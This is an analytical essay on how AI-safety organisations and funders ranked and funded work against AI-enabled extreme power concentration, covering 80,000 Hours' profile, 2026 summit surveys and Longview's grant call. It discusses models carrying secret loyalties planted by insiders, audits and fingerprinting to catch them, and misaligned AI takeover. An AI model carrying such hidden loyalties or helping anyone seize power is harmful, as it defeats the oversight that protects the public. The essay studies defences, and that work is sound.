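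The 2024 profile shows how much that sort of comparison depends on which spending is counted. In it, 80,000 Hours estimated that $10 million to $100 million a year went to somewhat related work, such as defending democratic institutions. It also considered counting part of NATO's $1.2 trillion military budget, since NATO countries have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower, but concluded that almost none of these institutions were thinking about the worst scenarios. Discounting their spending for that reason is reasonable as long as the money does little to prevent those scenarios unintentionally.

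Hadshar is least sure about solvability, because so few people have tried to solve the problem. Her reasons for hope are much the same as Forethought's, chiefly that audits are feasible and that powerful people share an interest in limits, but she adds that the economic pressures may be too strong.

This picture is still more hopeful than the one from 2024. Clare had pointed out that totalitarian states usually fell to wars, uprisings or failed successions, which a reader choosing a career could do little about. By shifting its focus to the AI systems a plotter would need, 80,000 Hours found work its readers could do. A software engineer, for example, can learn to audit a model. So *T* may well have risen along with *p*, which makes it harder to attribute the new rank to a higher probability alone.

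80,000 Hours is also unusually willing to back problems when it is very uncertain what helps, or whether anything does, because it cares about expected value. Someone who wants good evidence that the work helps would rank power concentration lower, even if they fully agreed about the danger.

### A top problem that most readers shouldn't work on

80,000 Hours gave the December profile its highest rating but advised most people only to keep the risk in mind. Work on the problem could backfire, there are very few jobs, and Hadshar wasn't confident enough in any approach to direct lots of people towards it.

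This is consistent because the list compares what extra work on each problem could achieve, while a career choice also depends on which jobs exist and how well a person suits them. 80,000 Hours thinks someone may have 100 times the impact in a role that fits them better. Suppose a successful researcher on power concentration does ten times as much good as one on pandemics, but only one in fifty people who try power concentration research succeeds, while everyone who tries pandemic research does. Trying to work on power concentration then does a fifth as much good on average.

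However, this advice fits poorly with the problem's high ranking. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours defined emerging challenges as problems with few jobs, no established field and a real chance that people working on them would do harm. It later moved extreme power concentration to the top tier but kept the warnings from the lower one. Readers who see only the list will probably feel more encouraged to do this work than readers who open the profile.

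80,000 Hours says that for people well placed to help, working on extreme power concentration is "pretty likely to be your best option". It would like more of them to train AI systems to follow the law, audit models and guard them against tampering, build AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, or develop policies that spread power over AI more widely. It considers the policy work the least well defined.

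Many other readers already work at AI companies or in AI governance, where keeping the risk in mind could affect their decisions. For example, someone drafting a rule that restricts a dangerous model can ask which executives would still have access to it. Hadshar suggests that people work on something else if they lack good judgement on such a sensitive subject and have nobody to give them good feedback.

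### Objections

Concentrated power might reduce other AI risks by ending the race to build AI, ruling out great-power wars, and keeping technology for making bioweapons in fewer hands. Hadshar answers that regulation, international agreements and better alignment research could deal with these dangers without a dictator. The struggle for power could also be more dangerous than the world that follows it, because rivals who fear permanent defeat will take bigger risks. She thinks it is unclear whether concentration would help or hurt overall. This is fair, but it means part of the case for ranking the problem second depends on a trade-off that nobody has worked out.

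Others might accept that power will become concentrated and still expect a good outcome. Hadshar considers three reasons they might do so. People in general might be wealthy, rulers might have less need for repression, and the winners might be unusually competent people who took power reluctantly to stop a reckless race. She doesn't find this last reason very convincing, arguing that even good rulers face temptation when nobody can remove them.

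Power may also stay distributed without any special effort. AI may improve less than expected, automated research may not give anyone a lasting lead, and voters, courts and rival companies will defend their own interests. Hadshar agrees that this is possible and replies only that the remaining risk is worrying enough. A probability estimate would have helped most here, because a reader who thinks existing institutions will cope nine times out of ten can't tell from the profile whether 80,000 Hours disagrees.

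If the problem is instead too hard to stop, effort spent on it is wasted. For example, one company might gain such a lead that its leaders could do as they liked. Hadshar replies that nobody knows yet how strong the forces concentrating power will be, and that more research may find better defences.

Warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone grabs power because they expect others to. Hadshar takes this objection more seriously than most of the others and calls the subject a bit of a minefield. She prefers work that would be hard for a plotter to misuse, such as transparency rules, to detailed accounts of how a takeover might happen. By that standard, some of the research that led 80,000 Hours to list the problem is among the riskier kinds.

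One reader liked the profile but complained that it left out what he considered the best solution, a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to use it well. Another thought that dangerous concentration of power might not require superintelligence, so a ban would have to start earlier. An effective ban would block the most extreme routes to concentrated power, such as a company whose AI outwits every government. But it would need worldwide enforcement, and the 2024 profile warned that totalitarians could capture the institutions that monitor dangerous technology. The omission is still notable because the profile discusses several measures that are just as uncertain.

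### What changed for readers

80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people moved into this work because of the profile, or how many advising calls or job listings concerned it. Its published work suggests a modest shift. In August 2025, its archive had nine items under AI-enabled power grabs and nine under power-seeking AI. By June 2026, the counts were 12 and 15. Power grabs had gained half as many new items as power-seeking AI, even though 80,000 Hours thought the problem might deserve extra people even more than AI takeover did. The new items may include long interviews, which count the same as short posts here.

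The podcasts probably reached more people than the profile's career advice did. 80,000 Hours released a long conversation with Hadshar and a reading of her article, as well as the interview with Davidson that led Formation Research to change direction. The career guide now lists the use of AI by "dictators and other actors" to concentrate power as one of the highest-ranking problems, so people with no particular interest in AI will come across the idea.

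80,000 Hours has hardly changed its career paths to match the ranking. Its June 2026 list of AI-focused paths includes governance, technical safety, security, hardware and advocacy, but not power concentration. Anyone who wants to work on the problem has to find an opening within one of those paths or create one. The profile refers them to Forethought's form, which closed about seven weeks after the new version of the profile appeared.

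Outside the organisation, *Small Wars Journal*, which covers military affairs, shared the list without assessing it, bringing it to readers who know far more about armies and coups than most AI researchers do. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving responded that the risk from extreme power concentration might be as great as that from AI takeover, or greater. They hoped ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027, and invited anyone with a plan to apply to their team for funding to change careers.

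## The February 2026 surveys of AI safety leaders

Two months after 80,000 Hours published its profile on power concentration, people working on existential risk answered two surveys about priorities. Both took place around the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In the larger survey, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to preventing people from using AI to take over. In the smaller one, 16 people ranked concentrated human power above misaligned AI.

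CEA supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes an earlier edition of the event. The organisers planned for about 160 attendees who worked on existential risk directly or indirectly, for example as grantmakers. Eight advisers chose some of the guests, and CEA asked about 25 other people to recommend less well-known ones. CEA said it wasn't trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. The 2026 guest list and its size aren't public, but CEA may well have chosen the guests in a similar way.

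### The larger survey

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers asked how likely a catastrophe was, by what year AGI was as likely as not to arrive, and where the community's resources should go.

For the last of these, respondents rated whether the community should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of a list of risks and fields, from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). AI-enabled human takeover, with a permanent authoritarian state as the example, averaged +0.78. "Better futures", which roughly means making the long-run future good as well as ensuring there is one, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14.

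The average for human takeover hides how strongly people felt, but some of this can be worked out. An average of +0.78 across 59 people is a total of 46 points. The 43 people who answered "more" or "much more" contributed one point each, plus an extra point for every "much more". So

46 = 43 + (number of "much more" answers) − (points lost to "less" and "much less")

Either most supporters wanted a moderate increase, or a fair number of people disagreed with them. If nobody wanted less, only three people wanted much more, and for ten people to have wanted much more, other people's answers must have subtracted seven points.

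The scores for misaligned AI add up to about −8, a very slight lean towards fewer resources. Eight people could have brought the total to zero by each answering one step higher. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so at least 30 of the 59 respondents were in the later group.

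The organisers didn't ask why, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 may think there is barely time to solve alignment, and that a dictator's plans won't matter if nobody can control the AI. Someone who expects it in 2040 may trust the people already working on alignment to make progress. Respondents who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in them.

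The dividing line at 2032 is also not very meaningful. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which includes a lot of manual work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Someone in the later group who answered 2034 could therefore still expect AI to do almost all office work by 2032.

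In a separate question, 58 people chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the US. About 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. That low ranking matters for power grabs because several defences Forethought proposes, such as audits for secret loyalties, are technical. Respondents who wanted more work on human takeover may have had laws and lobbying in mind, though the published results don't show which fields they chose.

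"Resources" can also mean people or money. In their summary of the memos attendees wrote for the meeting, the organisers reported broad agreement that AI safety was short of talent rather than funding. Someone who answered "more" for human takeover might therefore have wanted good researchers to switch to that subject, and seen little use in another grant programme.

### No probability for a human power grab

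The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

The surveys had no separate question about the probability of a human power grab, and it isn't clear how much of the 25% covers one. Respondents could count a permanent human dictatorship as human disempowerment or leave it out, depending on whether they were thinking of what Bales calls "domination" or "disenfranchisement".

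Respondents' comments show that they read the question very differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another reserved the term for futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. By that definition, whether a world dictatorship counted as disempowerment might depend on the dictator's values. A third respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and wasn't sure it would make the future bad. None of the published comments on this question mentioned a human dictator.

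The 25% can't be divided into human and AI takeover. It also isn't comparable to Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States, because the two estimates cover different events, places and periods.

The organisers could easily have added a second probability question, asking each respondent for the chance of a human power grab. They could then have checked whether people with higher estimates were the ones who wanted more resources for work on that risk. A strong relationship would have been some of the best evidence available that probability estimates influence priorities in this field. If people at 2% and people at 20% had both answered "more", that would have suggested they had other reasons for their priorities.

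### What a question about the margin measures

A question about the margin is about where the next bit of money or labour should go, given what everyone already spends. The answer therefore depends on *V* rather than on *p* alone.

Suppose a respondent thinks AI takeover has a probability of 20% and human takeover 5%. She considers them equally bad and equally tractable, but AI takeover already gets 20 times the resources. Then

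V(human takeover) / V(AI takeover) = (5% / 20%) × (20 / 1) = 5

She should answer "more" for human takeover, even though she thinks AI takeover is four times as likely. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* uses this sort of reasoning. It calls human power grabs with AI "totally neglected" and suggests that working on them is plausibly the best thing to do for someone who can make the subject more concrete and tractable.

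At least one respondent to the larger survey answered on this basis, writing that all the issues deserved much more support and that the scores mostly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another chose "more" for human takeover because it was an important threat and might be easier for politicians and the public to understand. A third respondent thought that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, but that an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those same agencies. This was partly a point about *R*, since the state will spend money on preventing bioterrorism whatever this community does but may not spend much on restraining itself.

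Answers about marginal spending also go out of date as spending changes. If funders had followed the respondents' advice and multiplied spending on human takeover risk by ten, the woman in the example would now get a ratio of about 0.5 (ignoring where the money came from). She would favor work on AI takeover risk again, even though her probabilities hadn't changed. Less enthusiasm for work on human takeover risk in a repeat survey could therefore mean that respondents had become less worried or that funders had followed their advice.

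Respondents may have interpreted the question differently. One commenter guessed that some wanted every worthwhile field to grow and gave each a positive score. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that giving more to one field meant taking resources from another. He therefore found the slight lean against work on misaligned AI unsurprising, although the organisers had called it perhaps the most surprising result.

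With a fixed total, the cut to misaligned AI could be small. If $100 million goes to misaligned AI and $5 million to human takeover, moving $5 million between them cuts the misaligned AI budget by 5% and doubles the human takeover budget. A respondent who thinks misaligned AI is by far the biggest danger could therefore reasonably answer "less" for it and "much more" for human takeover. This makes the −0.14 poor evidence that respondents had stopped worrying about misalignment.

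### MacAskill's survey of 16 people

William MacAskill ran the smaller survey and described it on 20 May 2026 in a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Hutchinson had noticed that longtermists, who give great weight to how the very distant future turns out, were paying more attention to dangers they don't expect to kill everyone, such as extreme power concentration. MacAskill offered his results as some evidence of this shift.

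He asked people to imagine allocating a highly capable person who could work productively in any of nine areas, and to rank those areas by priority.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
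| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Space governance |

(Acausal trade is the idea that agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other's choices.)

MacAskill combined the individual rankings with a Borda count. In the usual version with nine options, a first place earns eight points, a second place seven and so on down to zero. This rewards options that almost everybody ranks fairly high, so the winner may not be the most common first choice. For example, suppose nine of the 16 people had put misaligned AI first and concentrated power second, while the other seven put concentrated power first and misaligned AI fourth. The totals would be

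misaligned AI: 9 × 8 + 7 × 5 = 107
concentrated power: 9 × 7 + 7 × 8 = 119

In these invented rankings, concentrated power comes out ahead even though most people ranked misaligned AI higher. The order in the table therefore doesn't establish that most of the 16 would have chosen concentrated power over misaligned AI.

This question is also about the margin, because it concerns where one more person should go. It leaves out most of the practical obstacles that led 80,000 Hours to steer most of its readers away from the subject, because a highly capable person who can work productively on anything doesn't need an established field with jobs and supervisors.

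MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to the results because the sample was tiny and the respondents were probably unusual. If the summit was as big as the one planned for 2023, about a tenth of the attendees responded. MacAskill also co-founded Forethought, so people who like its research may have been more likely to answer. However, respondents didn't favor everything Forethought works on, ranking the character of AI systems sixth and space governance last.

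MacAskill's result fits Hutchinson's impression that priorities had changed, but it would also fit a group that had thought this way for years, since a single survey can't show change over time. Both surveys drew on the same meeting, so some people may have answered both, and the smaller survey adds little independent support to the larger.

### Were respondents selected and influenced?

The first critic in the comments on the larger survey was almost certainly Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The organiser addressed the critic as Jan, and another commenter placed him among people who study safety in terms of many interacting agents and of society, which matches Kulveit's description of his own work.

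The critic argued that the organisers had created an echo chamber. He said they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the group's most central members, polled them, and reported that the leaders of the field agreed. He named the ideas after places where their supporters work: Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an Oxford building that has housed effective altruist organisations. He said that several widely read memos by high-status people had urged more work on human takeover, and that the organisers had put these memos high on the reading list. He still found the survey useful in some sense, but guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

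Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted part of this. He agreed that the guests were heavily selected for their views, which he thought was fair for an event about existential risk. He also confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered the survey after reading the memos.

He doubted that this had influenced the answers much. The organisers picked out some memos at the start, but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI, such as power concentration, got a lot of votes, while some other memos the organisers had promoted got fewer. He had wanted to run the survey partly because he'd heard people disagree about how the community used its resources, so many respondents had probably already thought about the question. He believed many had answered before they engaged with the memos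 or saw the full agenda, but he didn't have full data on this.

The votes are decent evidence that promotion alone didn't make a memo popular. They are much weaker evidence about selection, because guests who already agreed with a memo would presumably vote for it. If the survey software recorded when each person answered, the organisers could compare people who responded before the memos went up with those who responded afterwards. Similar scores in both groups would mostly answer the complaint about the memos, but not the one about invitations.

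If a memo contained a good argument that a respondent hadn't considered, reading it may have improved their answer. The memo's influence would be more worrying if respondents deferred to a famous author, or if nobody circulated an equally good memo for the other side.

People who attend a summit on existential risk are more worried about AI than most experts, as another commenter pointed out. They probably also expect AGI sooner, so they would be a bad group to ask whether AI is dangerous. But this selection doesn't obviously favour human takeover over misaligned AI. If anything, people who had built careers on misalignment might want more money for their own field, so it is mildly surprising that they didn't.

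Attendees whose answers weren't published probably matter less in the larger survey. If there were 160 attendees and the other 101 all thought spending on human takeover was about right, the average would fall from +0.78 to about +0.29. Those 101 would have had to average −0.46 to bring the overall average to zero.

The invitations are a bigger problem. If the critic's 30% is accurate and refers to a share of people, the uninvited 70% would need to average about −0.33 to cancel the result, which is possible. A second critic listed five groups whose thinking differs from that of Constellation and Trajan House. Two were the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and those around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. People in these two groups mostly fear misaligned AI and might well object to moving effort away from that problem. The other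 three were academic machine-learning researchers, people around Anthropic, and researchers on multi-agent and social problems, a group in which the second critic included himself and Jan. An attendee replied that roughly half of the five groups were decently represented, but did not claim that this was enough.

The second critic cared more about who the respondents were within each group. He would call only a few people in each group thought leaders, and he thought everyone at such a gathering varied too much in level of leadership to be averaged together as "AI safety leaders". CEA's account of the 2023 event supports him, since it describes a deliberate mix of people. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks. He didn't know the guest list but expected the result to be neither very good nor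 very bad.

Hutchinson wrote in her post that she had become somewhat more inclined to prioritise risks that wouldn't cause extinction, but she was nervous that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons behind it. If many of the 43 people who wanted more work on human takeover reached their answers that way, those answers amount to far fewer than 43 independent opinions.

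## Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals

Within months of the February surveys, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was offering money for work on extreme power concentration, the subject respondents wanted to expand. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* closed on 2 July 2026. Longview gave no probability of such concentration and wrote that it lacked detailed forecasts of how this might happen.

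### The offer

One track paid for projects, programmes, new teams and new organisations. Longview expected a typical first grant to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals once there was evidence of success. A grant at the top of both ranges would total $3 million, three-quarters of what the Future of Life Institute offered for its whole 2024 programme.

The other track usually offered about three months of support to people who wanted to move into the field. Longview's examples included a professor buying time out of teaching, a former military officer turning to the oversight of military AI, and an investigative journalist who wants to monitor AI companies. Because the field has so few jobs, career funding lets people start before a job exists, although three months is a short time to find or create one.

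Longview excluded proposals that were partisan or aimed at influencing elections. It also couldn't fund individuals in India or China, or anyone operating in a long list of other places. That list included Russia, Hong Kong and Venezuela, the country Davidson had used as his case study of an executive coup.

Longview didn't publish a total budget or say whose money it was. One possible source is its Emerging Challenges Fund, which can back requests for proposals, but Longview reported that 2,171 donors gave that fund only $1.5 million in 2025. That wouldn't cover one year of the largest typical grant, so a sizable round needed other donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave Longview almost $16 million in general support in October 2024. Longview therefore isn't financially independent of the field's biggest funder, but a general grant is little evidence of what that funder thought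 of power concentration.

### Twelve areas

Longview describes three mechanisms, which closely match the dangers in Forethought's report on coups. Longview doesn't assign its twelve priority areas to these mechanisms, but most areas fit one mechanism better than the others.

| Mechanism | Priority areas that mainly address it |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | Oversight of AI in government; autonomous weapons; law-following AI; mass surveillance; political economy |
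| A few people keep the best AI | Policies of leading AI companies; computing power in democracies; AI tools for citizens |
| Models serve one person or group | AI integrity and secret loyalties |
| All of them | Foundational research; monitoring of new developments; field-building |

Surveillance belongs in the first row because a government that can cheaply monitor every judge and protester needs fewer informers and police. Political economy is there because a state funded by AI income could neglect its citizens, as in gradual disempowerment.

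The computing power area fits least well. Longview wants allied democracies to build more data centres, so that no single country holds most of the computing power and the group stays well ahead of authoritarian rivals. This could stop one country from dominating its allies, but it would do little to stop a president or chief executive inside one of those countries from seizing power. A large lead for the group would also be a form of exclusive access.

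**AI integrity and secret loyalties.** Audits of a finished model may miss a secret loyalty, so Longview asks for ways to protect and inspect the whole development process. Like Forethought, it suggests fingerprinting models. It also wants an independent registry to hold the fingerprints, because if the company held the only copy, an insider could replace both the model and its fingerprint.

But a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since registration, so it would not reveal a loyalty the insider planted earlier. Longview therefore also suggests logs of training data and procedures, which auditors could search for examples that teach the model to favour someone. It also suggests that companies be open about how they use their computing power. A company that used its chips for 100 days but logged only 80 days of work would then have to explain the other 20.

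These checks could backfire. A government that runs the registry could refuse to register models it dislikes and so gain control over what companies train. Longview warns of this kind of misuse and expects applicants to consider it carefully.

**Law-following AI.** Longview regards making AI obey the law as a minimum defence against its mass misuse, but notes that this is only partly a technical problem. Suppose a president cites a real emergency law and orders the government's AI agents to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts. The order looks valid, but the model predicts that a court will strike it down a month later. If the model obeys, the party may have no money for the election. If it refuses, it is making a judge's decision based on a prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, it will obstruct a lawful response to an emergency.

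The model could also pause and ask a court, which would work only if the court could answer within hours. And some dangerous orders are legal, because a legislature can vote to hand its powers to one person. Longview leaves these questions open and offers to fund guidance on such cases, technical work to make models follow the law reliably, and systems that let a government's AI report illegal requests. A reporting system needs a recipient the president can't dismiss, so this area depends heavily on the strength of existing institutions.

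**Oversight of AI in government.** Longview expects government use of AI to have the highest stakes. If AI agents replace officials, a leader no longer has to deal with slow procedures or staff who might refuse orders.

Longview's suggestions would replace some of these limits. Governments could be required to keep chat logs and agents' step-by-step traces as official records. Legislatures and courts could get their own AI, since a committee with a dozen staff can't review a week of work by a million agents. Longview would also support rules for government purchases of AI, training for inspectors general, and audits that reveal whether a system broke a rule without exposing all the data it handled. Well-kept traces could show more than human offices do now, because officials often settle things in unrecorded conversations. But the same logs would help a leader identify officials who had asked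 awkward questions, so Longview wants limits on how the logs are used and judicial control over access.

Longview plans to concentrate on democracies because it thinks it has much less chance of affecting how authoritarian governments use AI. This reasoning holds even if a power grab is more likely outside democracies.

### Acting without a forecast

Longview argues it is plausible that very advanced AI could let a small group gain extreme control, that key developments could occur within five years, and that escaping that control could then be extremely difficult. The last claim rests on the same reasons as earlier worries about stable totalitarianism. To support the five-year claim, Longview cites trends in AI systems' ability to work autonomously and the possibility of automating AI research.

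Is it reasonable to spend millions on this basis? A funder doesn't need to know *p* exactly. It needs to know whether *p* is high enough for the work to beat the alternatives. Suppose the alternative is work on AI takeover, which Davidson thought about 10% likely, and that the two outcomes are equally bad and equally tractable. With 1,000 people on AI alignment and control and 40 on power concentration, as in the earlier comparison, power concentration is the better choice if its probability is above

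10% × (40 / 1,000) = 0.4%

A funder who is sure that the risk of a power grab is between 2% and 20% would waste money on a better forecast, because no estimate in that range would change the decision.

The case is weaker if concentrated human power is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because the threshold rises to 4% and estimates of 2% and 20% now lead to opposite decisions. "Plausible" is also a very loose word, which many people would use for a one-in-ten chance and many for an even chance. If each of Longview's three claims is 50% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 12.5%. At 10% each, it is 0.1%, below even the lower threshold. The claims are also mostly about what could happen, so the risk also depends on whether anyone would try.

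Irreversibility strengthens the argument by raising *S*, since a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one, and by making delay more harmful. Suppose the chance of an irreversible step within five years is 5%, spread evenly, and a good forecast would take two years. A funder who waited for the forecast would do nothing about two percentage points of that risk. Waiting could still be right if the forecast were likely to show that the money would do much more good elsewhere. But Longview can learn while it makes grants, because the grants are short and two of its areas, foundational research and monitoring, fund better information.

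The five-year claim is therefore important to the case for acting now, but published estimates help least with it. Davidson, for example, gave no five-year figure. Longview's claim is easier to satisfy than a forecast of a coup, because it also covers hard-to-reverse steps toward one. Replacing most of an army's soldiers with robots under one person's command would arguably count, even if nobody ever misused the robots.

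A funder's estimate of the risk would affect the size of the budget more than the decision to begin. Under the same assumptions, a funder who puts the risk at 2% should stop favouring work on power concentration once about 200 people work on it. At 20%, the figure is 2,000. The first few grants look good at either estimate, but a programme of hundreds of millions of dollars looks good only at 20%.

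To choose among the twelve areas, Longview would need separate probabilities for the different routes to power. Say the total risk is 10%. If 8 percentage points come from company executives and 2 from heads of government, checks for secret loyalties deserve more money than government oversight, other things being equal. If those figures are reversed, government oversight deserves more, even though the total is still 10%. Longview says its areas aren't in order of priority, which is sensible because it doesn't have these figures or know what good applications it will get.

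According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, its staff pick neglected fields where quick progress is possible and solving the problem would have a huge impact. The likelihood of the problem isn't a separate criterion, though it could factor into their judgment of impact. For individual grants, staff write reports for donors that predict, in numbers, what the grant will achieve and how likely each result is. If they followed this process for the 2026 call, donors have seen probabilities that the public hasn't, although these may be about whether a project will succeed rather than whether anyone will seize power.

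### What Longview looked for

Longview's most distinctive requirement is that proposals focus tightly on extreme power concentration enabled by AI, rather than on neighbouring subjects such as AI safety, existing inequalities or general technology policy. A defence need not be specific to AI, since many checks on power work against any would-be ruler, but applicants must explain which mechanism of power concentration it would block. Some of the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grants, such as the one for a data-sharing system, would have had trouble meeting this standard.

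The rule on autonomous weapons is just as narrow. Longview was most interested in who would command future networks of far more autonomous weapons, and less in today's arguments about international humanitarian law or terrorists' use of drones. In political economy, by contrast, it listed mass unemployment, taxation and redistribution, which economists already study extensively. An applicant there could meet the requirement by showing how a policy affects the risk of despotism, but it isn't clear how strong a link Longview would require.

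Longview also wanted useful results within months and plans that account for AI advancing beyond its mid-2026 state. It assessed proposals on their theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks and cost-effectiveness. Coefficient Giving listed the same five criteria in an earlier call on AI governance, so they are weak evidence of how Longview views this particular problem. Longview is more specific about project risks. It warns that work on power concentration "could be misinterpreted and politicized, or could backfire in other ways", and asks applicants to consider who might misuse their results and whether the project could worsen other extreme risks, such as AI takeover.

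The research Longview wanted to fund was politically risky. AP's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026) reported in March that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to allow the government unrestricted military use of its technology. Longview invited proposals on nearly the same subject, the limits companies should set on the systems they provide to governments. It also wanted researchers to watch for cases where a government puts pressure on AI companies. In 2026, many readers would have taken even a careful study of these subjects as an attack on the president or a defence of Anthropic.

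The ban on partisan work only partly solves this, because Longview can't control how people interpret the work it funds. Applicants might protect their projects by proposing rules that would bind any administration, or by recruiting experts from both parties. The warning could also push cautious applicants towards safe academic topics and away from current events, where Longview says important developments are likely to be kept secret.

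### Since the deadline

Longview doesn't appear to have announced any awards, amounts or new organisations from the round, but this is only weak evidence that it made no grants. It planned to assess proposals as they arrived, so it may have approved some before July, and it often works through private donors. Grant notices can also come late. The Future of Life Institute published its notices more than eight months after its own deadline. With grants of 6 to 18 months, many of the projects would run into 2027.

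It will be hard to tell what Longview was most worried about until it publishes the awards. Many grants for audits of secret loyalties would suggest that it feared company insiders, while many for political economy would suggest a broader concern. The mix would also depend partly on who applied.

OpenAI did start work on a related question that summer, apparently unconnected with the call. In August, Dean Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) presented the blog of the company's new Strategic Futures team, which asks how free societies should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. Ball opened with James Madison's doubts that "parchment barriers" could restrain power. The team may do good work, but it belongs to a company whose executives Forethought and Longview want others to be able to check.

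### Other large funders

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have opened a comparable funding line in 2025 or 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered policy development, company policy, law and international agreements, among other subjects. Its two examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe were misuse by malicious people and loss of control over autonomous systems. A power grab is a kind of misuse, and a project on audits or the law of military AI could have fitted, but applicants had to make the connection to power grabs themselves.

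When Coefficient closed the call, it said it would expand its overall giving to AI governance in 2026 and have its staff spend more time finding important gaps themselves. Some of that money may go to power concentration, since at least one of its grantmakers had already shown interest in the subject. If Coefficient seeks out projects privately, it could spend a lot on the subject without announcing a programme.

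Coefficient Giving's public calls covered other topics. It sought biosecurity proposals until May, partly because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another call, worth $10–30 million, on AI and global health, with particular attention to poorer countries. In February, Coefficient announced that it had decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund, in an update to a *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Coefficient didn't connect this decision with power concentration, but the decision removes one natural source of money for the forecasts Longview says it lacks.

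The closest match is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which repeated its Freedom and Fairness tracks with $2–4 million each. In the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom track's aims include free speech, privacy and the right of separate territories to govern themselves, while Fairness covers monopolies in the development and control of advanced AI. Its *S-Process Tracks* calls AI a "force-multiplier for those who wish to control others". The fund again gave no probability. It expected to announce its recommendations in September, but they don't seem to be public yet.

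| Funder | Public line in 2026 | Money | Place of power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Request for proposals | Total not published | The whole subject |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Freedom and Fairness tracks | $4–8 million | One concern among several |
| Coefficient Giving | AI governance call | Total not published | Not named |
| EA Funds | Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Could fit under governance after AGI |
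| OpenAI Foundation | Giving across several fields | At least $1 billion | Not named |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI, has by far the most money of the funders in the table. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists health, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which covers model safety, young users and biological threats, among the foundation's plans. Because its wealth depends on OpenAI, the foundation would have an obvious conflict of interest in funding work to limit the company's power.

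Outside AI safety, a coalition of foundations is putting $500 million towards AI that serves the public interest, according to AP. Michele Jawando, a co-chair of the coalition, argues that a handful of companies shouldn't set the rules for such powerful tools. Her concern is close to Longview's. But the work AP describes at her own organisation, Omidyar Network, covers topics such as AI literacy, data centres and fashion models' rights over digital copies of themselves, and most of it would probably fail Longview's test of focus.

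EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, launched its Transformative AI Fund mainly because it expects much more money to arrive. It cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give, and argues that the field has too few organisations to use it well. If 0.1% of that went to preventing extreme power concentration, the problem would receive $37–100 million a year and be much less neglected. Funders would then have far more reason to care whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

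## How much the estimates explain, compared with other causes

No one in the five cases publicly justified a decision by giving the probability of a human power grab. The stated reasons overlap a good deal, and so do the people involved.

| When | Decision | Stated reason | Power grab probability cited | Links to earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Future of Life Institute offers up to $4 million | AI is already concentrating power | None | Its board member Tallinn also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
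| April 2025 | Forethought publishes its report on coups | Serious risk, much more neglected than AI takeover | None | Two authors did most of the research at Open Philanthropy |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 80,000 Hours ranks the problem near the top, then second | Severe, urgent and neglected | None for the whole risk | Used Forethought's report; Hadshar wrote the longer profile |
| February 2026 | 43 of 59 summit attendees want more resources for it; a survey of 16 ranks it first | Organisers didn't ask; some comments mention neglectedness | None | MacAskill, a co-founder of Forethought, ran the smaller survey |
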